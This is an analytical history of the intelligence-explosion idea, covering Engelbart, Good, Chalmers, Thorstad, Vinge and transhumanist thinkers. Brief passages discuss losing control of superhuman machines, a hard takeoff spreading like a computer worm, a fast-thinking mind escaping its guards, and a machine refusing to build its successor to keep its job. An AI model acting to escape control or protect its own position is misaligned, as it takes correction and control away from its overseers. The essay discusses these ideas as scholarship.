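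This history counts against rapid compounding, at least outside the laboratory. The mouse and the linked document made many people more productive, but they took about two decades to spread widely, and most of the people who received them were not building the next generation of tools. Engelbart foresaw this danger in 1962, when he wrote that getting people to accept the new techniques might become the most critical problem. Software developers did keep bootstrapping, using older editors and compilers to write new ones, and this may well have sped up their work. But computing power and the number of programmers also grew enormously over the same period, so the same difficulty of separating the causes arises on a larger scale.

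### From the person to the organization

After losing his laboratory, Engelbart put more emphasis on organizations. He divided their work into three levels, A, B and C. In a hospital, A is treating patients, and B is redesigning patient records to help doctors treat them better. C is improving how the hospital carries out such redesigns, for example by learning to test each one on a single ward before introducing it everywhere. Better records improve treatment once, which is a level effect, while a better redesign process helps every later project and so can have a growth effect.

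Suppose B-level work makes the hospital 2% more productive each year. After twenty years it is about 49% more productive than when it started. If a C-level reform raises the yearly gain to 3%, the figure is about 81%. For growth to keep accelerating, however, C-level work would have to keep raising the rate, and each reform of the redesign process might well be harder to find than the last.

Engelbart also proposed that organizations share their C-level work through what he called networked improvement communities. A hospital and an airline have little in common at level A, but both need to know how to introduce a new system without disrupting the work it is meant to help. In a 2002 talk, quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis, he said the payoff from computers would come from using them to bring communities of people together.

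The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* presents the 1962 study as already concerned with how teams could work smarter. That description fits Engelbart's later work better than the report itself, whose abstract refers to the "individual human being". However, Engelbart in effect treated the individual as a small organization. He compared a single mind handling a complex task to a network of contractors and subcontractors, each of whom plans and supervises the work of those below. Talent in this network is limited, so any used for supervision is unavailable for the work itself. The remedies he proposed, such as clearer records and better procedures, are the kind a manager might recommend.

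Engelbart's position lies between those of people who want to enhance minds and people who explain progress by institutions. How long a gain lasts depends partly on whether it belongs to a person or an organization. An organization can keep a good method after everyone who devised it has left, whereas a person's training is lost when they die. But an organization can also abandon the method when a new director arrives or a sponsor loses interest, as happened at Engelbart's own laboratory.

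Level C is particularly hard to fund. The hospital pays for C-level work now, but patients benefit only after it has led to better redesigns and those have led to better treatment. In a retrospective published by the Doug Engelbart Institute, Engelbart recalled an early worry that projects for sweeping change have no normal source of government or business revenue. Sharing the cost across a network makes C-level work cheaper for each member, but it also gives each member a reason to let the others pay, particularly if they are competitors and will all receive the results.

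## Good's intelligence explosion, 1965

Engelbart's loop was limited by how fast people could build new tools and learn to use them. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described a loop that needs people only at the beginning. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology and nobody had to work any more. He thought this could end in a Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

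The best-known version of the argument appeared six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

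People who quote this passage sometimes drop the condition at the end. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who later extended the argument to enhanced humans, keeps it in *Technological Singularity* (1993). In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stops quoting just before it.

### What the machine would be worth, and how Good hoped to build it

Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He gave little argument for this. He wrote that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and that machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" as well as the social problems that the machines themselves would cause. The phrase "microbes and men" suggests disease and war, but he named no particular danger and did not explain why the machine had to be built early.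 He also admitted that the human race might become redundant. In a 1998 biographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that the sign was uncertain. If the value is positive, even a tiny chance of success justifies a large investment, but the uncertain sign undermines this argument, because a tiny chance of an equally large loss is just as good a reason not to build the machine.

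Good guessed that $100 billion might pay for simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, which was then less than a three-hundredth of the cost. Until an ultraintelligent machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in very close partnership, much as Licklider did. He hoped that by about 1980 the achievements of such partnerships would persuade donors to pay for the next stage.

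The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He didn't explain this estimate, although an ultraintelligent machine would have to be far more intelligent than any human. Doubling the number of neurons might not be enough, since Good himself cited a finding that whales have about three times as many neurons as humans. He joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

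Most of the paper is about the brain, because Good thought people would have to understand it better before they could design the machine. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a word or idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for up to about half a second. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies, that typically stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up. Those still active help determine which thought comes next. He used this to explain how the mathematician A. C. Aitken could recite hundreds of digits of π. The last six digits together can determine the next one, although a single digit can't, so traces of those six would be enough for him to recall it.

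Good expected a large network of artificial neurons to learn language through reward and punishment, so its builders would not need a complete theory of meaning. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on his theory of the brain, because it assumes that the first ultraintelligent machine exists and concerns only what happens next. He thought it more likely than not that people would build this machine before 2000, which underestimated the difficulty. His guess about the design was much more accurate, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are large artificial neural networks with a good command of language.

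### The argument step by step

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
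3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to continue.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to do it faster. The second premise requires what he calls an extendible method, which its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Computer programs are usually extendible, but a perfect brain simulation isn't, because simulating the same brain more accurately won't make it more intelligent.

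Good's reasoning supports the third premise. If people built the first AI+ and it is better than people at designing machines, it should be able to design something better than itself. This step is less secure than it sounds, because "better at designing" can mean two things. A machine might find in a week a design that would take people a year, or it might find designs that people would never reach. The first ability doesn't imply the second. Good needs the second, and he also needs every later machine to be able to find designs that the one before it would never reach.

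Chalmers supplies the missing assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. He also gives the opposite case, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% gain. The table adds a case between these two and starts each series at 1.

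| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.33 | 1.56 | about 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

In all three cases every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but only the first produces anything like an explosion. Having no upper limit isn't enough either, since intelligence in the second row grows for ever but very slowly. The thesis needn't hold for ever, however. Chalmers suggests that a hundredfold increase might count as superintelligence, and 49 generations would be enough to reach that.

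The thesis is that each generation of machines could design a better one, but an explosion also requires each generation to do so. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is that people or machines might choose not to create their successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, since a foreign power might then build it first.

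### Faster thinking and better thinking

An explosion in speed is a separate possibility. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over designing them. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as with k = 2 in the growth equation, so the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. The AI systems produce designs no better than a patient human engineer could have produced, but they produce them sooner.

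Chalmers combines the speed and intelligence explosions by supposing that each new machine is twice as fast as its designer and 10% more intelligent. The gains in intelligence take the series beyond human ability. At two years each, 49 generations would take 98 years, but doubling the speed halves the time each generation takes, which reduces the total to just under four years.

The four-year figure assumes that everything speeds up along with the thinking. By the 49th generation, a machine would have about a fifth of a microsecond to design and build its successor, which is too little time to manufacture anything. If each generation takes at least a month, the series lasts about seven and a half years, which is nearly twice as long but still very fast. Whether a minimum cycle time defeats the argument for machines therefore depends on how long that minimum is.

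### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues mainly against the proportionality thesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain live deeper and are harder to fool. In drug research, for instance, a billion dollars paid for more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

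The best reply is that research effort can grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum makes this point under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Suppose each doubling of ability requires one and a half times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research that the machines do in a year. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If each doubling required three times as much research, it would take one and a half times as long as the last. Thorstad's examples show that difficulty rises, but that is true in both cases. To tell which case applies, one has to measure how fast difficulty rises in AI research and compare that with the growth in effort.

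Thorstad also objects that fast growth usually doesn't last. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026, but the United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100. One reader of the summary asked why an explosion had to last more than a few days. Thorstad answered that a short burst of growth can be impressive without being a break in human history. The reader replied that the break comes as soon as humans are no longer the most intelligent agents. I think a short burst might be enough for people to lose control, but it wouldn't produce a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's.

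Chalmers offers only brief evidence for proportionality. He notes that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him, but they didn't design computers.

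Chalmers had already answered the charge of confusion by leaving intelligence out of the argument. The argument works for any ability that makes a system better at creating systems with that same ability. Programming is a plausible example, since a good enough programmer could write a program that programs even better. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would also grow if they correlate with programming ability. Thorstad replies that Turing's computers arguably had no design ability at all, so they were not even the first step in such a series. This is a good objection to the example, but it has less force against AI systems that now do part of the research at the companies that build them. Still, doing some research under supervision falls far short of proportionate gains over 49 generations.

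Two further objections are that physics limits computing hardware and that extra computing power brings weak returns. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for long. Chalmers grants that physics sets limits but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to them. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Across chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear improvement. This is a good reason not to treat hardware as a measure of intelligence. But whether the improvement was linear depends on the scale used, as Ord's chess example showed, and better algorithms can raise ability without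 more hardware.

### An enhanced person in place of the machine

Good's reasoning applies whether the designer is a machine or a person. Suppose that geneticists produce a woman more intelligent than anyone before her, and that she takes up genetics. The first premise then needs no defence, because humans already have human-level intelligence. The case also avoids Thorstad's objection that Turing's computers may have had no design ability, because an enhanced person can do research.

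The second premise becomes harder to support. Chalmers says that the standard way to make human-level intelligence is reproduction, and that better sex doesn't lead to more intelligent babies. Genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible, and he also mentions drugs, surgery, education and brain implants. Each of these methods would have to keep producing gains after its first gain.

The proportionality thesis is no more certain for people than for machines. It requires that the woman's general intelligence make her better at enhancement research in particular, and the next improvement may be harder to find than the one that produced her. Even if the thesis holds, three features of human beings weaken the argument.

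Once a company has one AI system that does good research, it can run thousands of copies if it has enough computing power. People can't be copied, so a programme that produced a thousand enhanced children would add at most a thousand researchers about 25 years later, and probably far fewer, because the children would choose their own careers.

People are also slower to modify than Good's machine, which could improve itself with new equipment. If a geneticist discovers a better combination of genes, her own brain has already developed, so only a later generation benefits. Drugs and implants could help adults, but Chalmers expects the speed of biological tissue, and perhaps the brain's architecture, to limit any enhancement that keeps a biological core.

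The last difficulty is the time people take to mature. At 25 years a generation, the 49 generations in the table would take 1,225 years. After 300 years, ability would have risen only about threefold. Faster thinking speeds up progress much less in people than in machines, because the children of quick-thinking parents don't grow up any sooner.

Chalmers makes a similar calculation in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that existing trends, including the rise of about three IQ points a decade in many countries, would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that this would add at best 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but not AI++. His reply leaves open whether enhancement could do better than the existing trend.

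Like the machine in Good's story, enhanced people could refuse to continue, and they would have more ways to do so. They could take up other work, decline to enhance their children or vote to ban the practice. But Good's condition that the machine be docile is less of a worry with enhanced people. Chalmers expects minds based on human ones to keep roughly human values, which are imperfect in ways people already understand.

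Enhancement could still start an explosion without sustaining it. If one generation of enhanced scientists could build Good's ultraintelligent machine, the later steps would not have to wait for children to grow up. Chalmers thinks biological enhancement would play roughly this role, as "at best a first stage".

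## Vinge's four roads to the Singularity, 1993

Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who extended Good's argument to enhanced people, was also a mathematician at San Diego State University. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described four roads to greater-than-human intelligence:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
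2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge called the arrival of such intelligence the Singularity, and he saw the number of roads as a reason for confidence that it would come. But having four roads instead of one makes success much more likely only if they can fail separately. If each had a 30% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 76%. If they all depended on the same thing, it could be as low as 30%. Vinge wrote that the first three depended on better computer hardware. In his 2003 annotations to the magazine version of the paper, *Technological Singularity*, he added that the fourth did too, indirectly.

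Vinge expected the event within thirty years, largely because of the hardware trend. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought this range reasonable in 2003, and he kept to it in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk to AI researchers.

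The dates relied on estimates of the brain's computing power, which varied enormously. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes in about 20 years and the second in about 66, around 2058. This uncertainty matters less for intelligence amplification, because the person already has a brain and the computer only has to add to it.

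### Why Vinge expected a runaway

Vinge thought that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads. Natural selection takes a generation to test a thicker coat of fur, as animals live through winters with and without it, but a person can imagine the winter and sew a coat before the snow comes. Superhuman minds, whichever road produced them, would run such simulations much faster still, and could create even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

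The comparison with natural selection supports a large jump in the pace of progress, or a higher c in the growth equation. It gives less support to the claim that the intervals keep getting shorter, which requires k above 1. On that claim, Vinge wrote only that there seemed to be no reason why it shouldn't happen. One possible reason is that an imagined trial is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. If nobody knows what a gene does in a developing brain, even a very fast-thinking geneticist has to change it and wait for the result.

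In his 2003 notes, Vinge named a different objection as the strongest, that hardware might keep improving while programmers failed to organize it into anything superhuman. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Exponential progress in hardware would then bring only linear gains, the pattern Thorstad later pointed to in chess and Go.

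The word "singularity" predates Vinge's theory. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how ever-accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technological progress made by human minds. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, because without it people would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

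Human understanding limits progress less than one person's capacity suggests. Suppose chemists discovered a million useful drugs a year and each doctor could learn about only fifty. No doctor could use most of them, and on Vinge's view only a greater mind could remove this bottleneck. But 20,000 specialists could cover all the drugs between them, if each patient could find the right specialist.

Vinge's version also did not require anything to become infinite. In Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he explained the term by analogy with singularities in mathematics, where some regularity breaks down, and in physics, where the rules change profoundly.

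### Why enhancing people might be easier

Vinge used the name Intelligence Amplification (IA) for networks and close interfaces, and in 2005 he also included biological enhancement. He thought IA was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. An interface designer can start with a working mind instead of having to work out what a mind is and build all of it, as an AI engineer must. For example, the designer of a medical system can rely on the doctor to notice that a patient is frightened and have the computer check for dangerous drug combinations.

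This is a good argument for tools that stay outside the head. It is weaker for tools placed deeper in the brain, because anyone who connects a computer there has to understand the part it connects to, and IA was supposed to avoid that work. Vinge also overestimated how much AI researchers would need to understand about human minds. The leading AI systems of 2026 got their abilities through training, and their builders understand only partly how they work. Vinge later suggested that programming might become an exercise in training and teaching (Vinge 2005, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*).

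Vinge offered a precedent from biology, the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life as we know it began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind based on growing crystals. The precedent shows how something new can develop by building on something old, but it is not very reassuring about what happens to the old, because if Cairns-Smith was right, the adjunct took over and the crystal life disappeared.

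Vinge also thought IA was already under way, mostly without its developers recognizing it. He considered every improvement in people's access to information, or in their ability to share it, to be in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. By this definition, even a better library catalogue counts as IA. IA is therefore almost certainly happening, but its progress is weak evidence for a coming Singularity.

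Vinge did not acknowledge the earlier work on IA. His paper lists thirty numbered sources, nine of them works of fiction, and none is by Ashby, Licklider or Engelbart. "Intelligence amplification" is close to Ashby's term, though, and Vinge's proposal for "human/computer symbiosis in art" echoes Licklider's title. He cites Good, but he did not look closely at Good's paper until he was preparing his 2003 notes, when he found that Good had already proposed a symbiosis of people and machines, and even human-computer chess teams. Vinge may have read Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart without citing them, but he said little about how long people take to learn new tools, a problem that had troubled Engelbart's laboratory for years.

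### From chess teams to brain links

Most of the projects Vinge proposed needed no surgery. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he doubted that anyone had done much work on how much better a person with a program might play. He wanted decision-support programs to take guidance from their users as well as give it. He suggested something like rules of order for office networks, to keep a group focused and separate its members' expertise from their egos.

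Vinge thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring the Singularity before anything else. As evidence, he pointed to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity without the help administrators gave one another there.

Vinge saw direct links to the brain as a longer-term possibility. He thought a slow link might not need precise placement, because the brain could learn to use it. Even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. At 5 bits a character, enough to distinguish 32 signs, such a link carries about 200 words a minute. That is somewhat faster than most people talk, so it would give a healthy person little that she didn't already have.

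A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was forming, starting with experiments on animal embryos.

Vinge had imagined a much faster link in his first story about enhanced intelligence, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). The table compares the three, assuming a 300-page book of 600,000 characters at 5 bits each.

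| Link | Bits per second | Time to send the book |
|---|---|---|
| Slow brain link | 100 | over 8 hours |
| Optic nerve | about 1 million | 3 seconds |
| The link in "Bookworm, Run!" | more than 1 billion | under 3 milliseconds |

### "Bookworm, Run!"

In his introduction to the story in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that he wrote it in 1962, in his last year of high school. He had planned to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer, a link first tested on chimpanzees. His younger sister told him that everything except the chimpanzee sounded dull, so he made the chimpanzee the hero.

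Norman Simmons, the chimpanzee, shares his thinking with a computer hidden in a maze of tunnels. The scientists forget to disconnect the computer from the government's central files, and Norman absorbs every secret the United States has. He then learns that the punishment for knowing them is death, and flees towards Canada.

The story distinguishes having information from understanding it. Norman has access to everything the government knows about plasma physics, but it overwhelms him. A scientist explains that if Norman wondered about differential equations, he would have to work through the same preliminary material a child does, although he could get from algebra well into calculus in a couple of hours. The fast link in the table would therefore greatly shorten Norman's schooling, but he would still need to learn the material.

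Vinge never wrote the planned sequel about an enhanced human. When he tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, a web page about writing intelligent characters, reproduces Vinge's account of what this taught him. His straightforward extrapolation of a technology had failed at the point where it required him to imagine minds greater than his own, and he came to think that real history would reach such a point too. He first argued this outside fiction in a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

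However, a novelist's difficulty is only limited evidence about history. According to the same web page, people who can't predict a strong chess program's moves may still be able to predict that it will win. Likewise, an economist might forecast that a superhuman engineer would make electricity cheaper, without knowing how.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

In the 1993 paper, Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that runs faster. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards would have nearly two years to plan for every minute that passed for them, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape. Strong superhumanity would be more than speed, though Vinge found it hard to say exactly what. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind. At a million times normal speed, it would live a thousand years in under nine hours, but Vinge doubted that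 those years would add up to any human insight. He added, in an aside that the magazine version leaves out, that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

By this standard, a drug or implant that only made people think faster would produce weak superhumanity. Unlike the dog, however, a person with a thousand years to think could keep notes, study the brain and perhaps work out how to rewire it. Weak superhumanity might therefore lead to the strong kind, as long as the necessary experiments didn't take too long.

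The distinction also weakens Vinge's comparison with natural selection. The step from animals to humans brought a new ability, simulating the world in the head, whereas the next step, as he described it, would only run the simulations faster.

An interface that only delivers facts faster would not produce strong superhumanity either. Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test. But such tests consist of questions that some people can answer, so a perfect score can't show that the person and computer together exceed human ability. For strong superhumanity, the computer would have to take part in the thinking, as it does for Norman, who reads and argues about economics, which speed alone would not let a chimpanzee do. Of the real projects on Vinge's list, the electrodes in a growing brain come closest to this,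 but they would do nothing for adults, and each human trial would take a generation.

IA faces a further difficulty if the computer does most of the thinking. In his 2010 talk, Vinge paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin's suggestion that computers might form a "neo-neocortex" that supplied the processing power, while the organic part supplied desires and goals. In that partnership, the superhuman ability would belong to the machine. Somebody would first have to build a machine with that ability, so IA would depend on the AI research to which it was supposed to be the easier alternative.

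Networks do little better by Vinge's standard. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech and to copy and merge parts of themselves. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) compared them to bacteria, which exchange genes across very different types, and to business corporations, which can grow or shrink and often preserve the knowledge of the losers. People on the internet still exchange words only as fast as they can read and type. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". That may be true, but if it is enough to count as superhuman intelligence, then superhuman intelligence existed long before computers.

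Biology is the best candidate for the strong kind, because it could change the brain itself. Evolution produced human brains from those of apes, although it took millions of years. Yet Vinge gave this road the least attention in 1993, and in 2010 he said biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context.

### Whether enhanced people would be safer

Vinge had hoped that IA would be clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change themselves. By the end of his 1993 discussion, he was sure of little except that IA might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". The general in "Bookworm, Run!" similarly fears that the experiment takes control away from people and gives it to others, and he wonders what enhanced humans will be like.

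Vinge also worried that evolution has made people treat competition as deadly, and that greater intelligence would not change this. A machine designed from scratch might be more benign. In 2005 he credited a similar argument to his friend Mike Gannis, who joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. Chalmers was more reassured than Vinge by the human traits that enhanced minds would inherit. Neither view settles whether enhanced humans or machines would be safer. A machine might lack human sympathy as well as human aggression, and AI systems trained on human writing do not start from scratch.

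Vinge still thought IA could help make the transition gradual. His 2003 notes define a hard takeoff as lasting a few hundred hours and a soft one as lasting decades or more. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, he argued that a hard takeoff was possible partly because malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread so quickly. That mechanism applies to computers, since nobody can send an upgrade to millions of brains overnight. In the September 2005 talk, he suggested that IA might let researchers keep up with events near the runaway, and let large numbers of thoughtful people advise them. He wanted governments to encourage public research, because they couldn't stop secret military research, and wanted as many people as possible to benefit.

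This would help only if enhanced people could keep pace with the machines. According to Brand's summary, *Non-Singularity scenarios*, by 2007 Vinge expected artificial intelligences to drive the transition and to pass human ability with shocking suddenness. Gradual progress in intelligence amplification would not prevent a hard takeoff in AI.

In 2010 Vinge observed that many enthusiasts regarded IA as "a safe and comforting path". If people became steadily more intelligent, the Singularity might be as easy to follow as earlier technological revolutions. He doubted that extreme IA would be especially safe if it came abruptly, but allowed that it could come gradually. Even then, it is comforting only if each person remains the same person throughout. Vinge's account of strong superhumanity makes that doubtful, because minds that merge, divide and grow without limit may have little in common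 with the people who first agreed to the enhancement.

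## How the transhumanist movement took up intelligence increase, then turned to machines

Merged minds were an old idea by the time Vinge wrote about them. In 1929 the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, described brains joined by wire or radio into a "compound mind" that would replace its older members as they died. He was partly answering the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had predicted in 1923 that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. Bernal thought changes to heredity would be slow and ultimately limited by flesh and blood, so he proposed surgery instead.

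In Bernal's scheme, which he called a fable, a person would live in an ordinary body for 60 to 120 years. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to telescopes, radio receivers and mechanical hands. He expected transformed people to take control of the medical profession quickly and run the later operations, so they would go on to improve the method themselves.

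This is a feedback loop, but Bernal drew no conclusion about its speed. New recruits would arrive slowly, because each would first spend at least sixty years in their original body. Those already transformed might live for 300 to 1,000 years and could add new organs at any time, so most of the acceleration would have to come from them. Bernal also wrote that nobody could predict how the surgery would affect the mind, and that it might wreck the whole organism or greatly increase its mental grasp.

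He considered the objection that people could get the same benefits from instruments outside the body. He replied that human physiology and psychology would eventually become the limiting factor, though possibly not for a long time. Ashby and Engelbart later disagreed over whether that time had come.

### More intelligence without a takeoff

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, gave the movement its name. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) dates the passage proposing the word to 1927, but the same sentences end Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism*. The historians Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak found that Huxley had used the word in a 1951 lecture.

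Huxley thought that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual potential. His remedies were better education, a better social environment (he called ugly towns immoral) and training in spiritual experience, which he thought people could learn as they learn tennis. He proposed no machines or surgery. Such a programme has a limit, because once schools have developed all of a child's potential, further gains require a child with more potential. Huxley still expected it to produce people as different from us as we are from Peking man.

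The American physics teacher Robert Ettinger cared more about death. He launched cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can restore them. The web page for his 1972 book *Man into Superman* promises frozen patients "revival, repair, rejuvenation, and improvement". Netgain Research's *Robert Ettinger* (2023) quotes him on a "discontinuity in history" between mortal humanity and immortal transhumanity. The phrase resembles Vinge's Singularity, but the break it describes comes from the end of death and does not require anyone to get better at raising intelligence.

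F. M. Esfandiary, who changed his name to FM-2030, taught future studies in New York in the 1960s. He used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, and in a 1989 book he listed the signs of one, including prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications and frequent international travel. Bostrom objects that nobody ever explained why someone who has had plastic surgery and flies often is closer to posthumanity than other people. The objection is fair, and the list also has little to do with intelligence.

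Intelligence was more prominent in the work of the psychologist Timothy Leary, who is better known for promoting LSD. The list of his books in *Neuropolitics* begins with his 1946 master's thesis, "The Dimensions of Intelligence". His slogan in the 1970s was SMI²LE, which stood for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. The Outline traces it to his book *Terra II* (1974). McCray (2013) writes in *Timothy Leary SMI²LEs at Carl Sagan* that Leary campaigned for SMI²LE after leaving prison in 1976 and borrowed from the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for space colonies, while O'Neill kept his distance.

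In *Space Migration*, a typescript from about 1977, Leary told his readers that they would all witness "an incredible acceleration in human intelligence". He also predicted that within a decade or two more than half of them would live in, work in or visit miniature earths in high orbit. By 1997 only a few hundred people had been to space. The prediction about intelligence is harder to check because Leary attached no measure to it. He did argue that people would have to become more intelligent before they could migrate into space, but that doesn't imply that each gain in intelligence would speed up the next one.

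The novelist Robert Anton Wilson adopted Leary's phrase "intelligence intensification" and tried to supply the mathematics. In *Human Intelligence Increase*, Wilson (1980) forecast more change in the next 40 years than in the previous 4,000. Ordinary exponential growth is enough to produce this, without a runaway. If something has grown from 1 to 64 by doubling, its next doubling adds 64, more than all its earlier growth combined. Anything that doubles in less than 40 years therefore fits Wilson's forecast.

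Wilson also examined a faster law, proposed by the historian Henry Adams, in which each era of history lasts the square root of the one before. On this law, 90,000 years of early humanity led to 300 years of science, and the next era should have taken about 17 years. Wilson rejected it because events had not moved that fast. A worse problem is that the result depends on the unit of time. Counted in months, the same 90,000 years lead to an era of about 87 years instead of 300. Wilson preferred the engineer Alfred Korzybski's suggestion that knowledge grows roughly as 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the doublings come at equal intervals, this is the case k = 1 in the growth equation.

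But Wilson also endorsed the designer Buckminster Fuller's claim that any two ideas, put together, produce a third. Taken literally, this implies runaway growth. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the opportunities for new ones, and k is about 2. Wilson did not draw this conclusion. To justify it, he would have had to assume that people's capacity to compare ideas and see what follows grows as fast as the number of pairs, which having more ideas does not guarantee.

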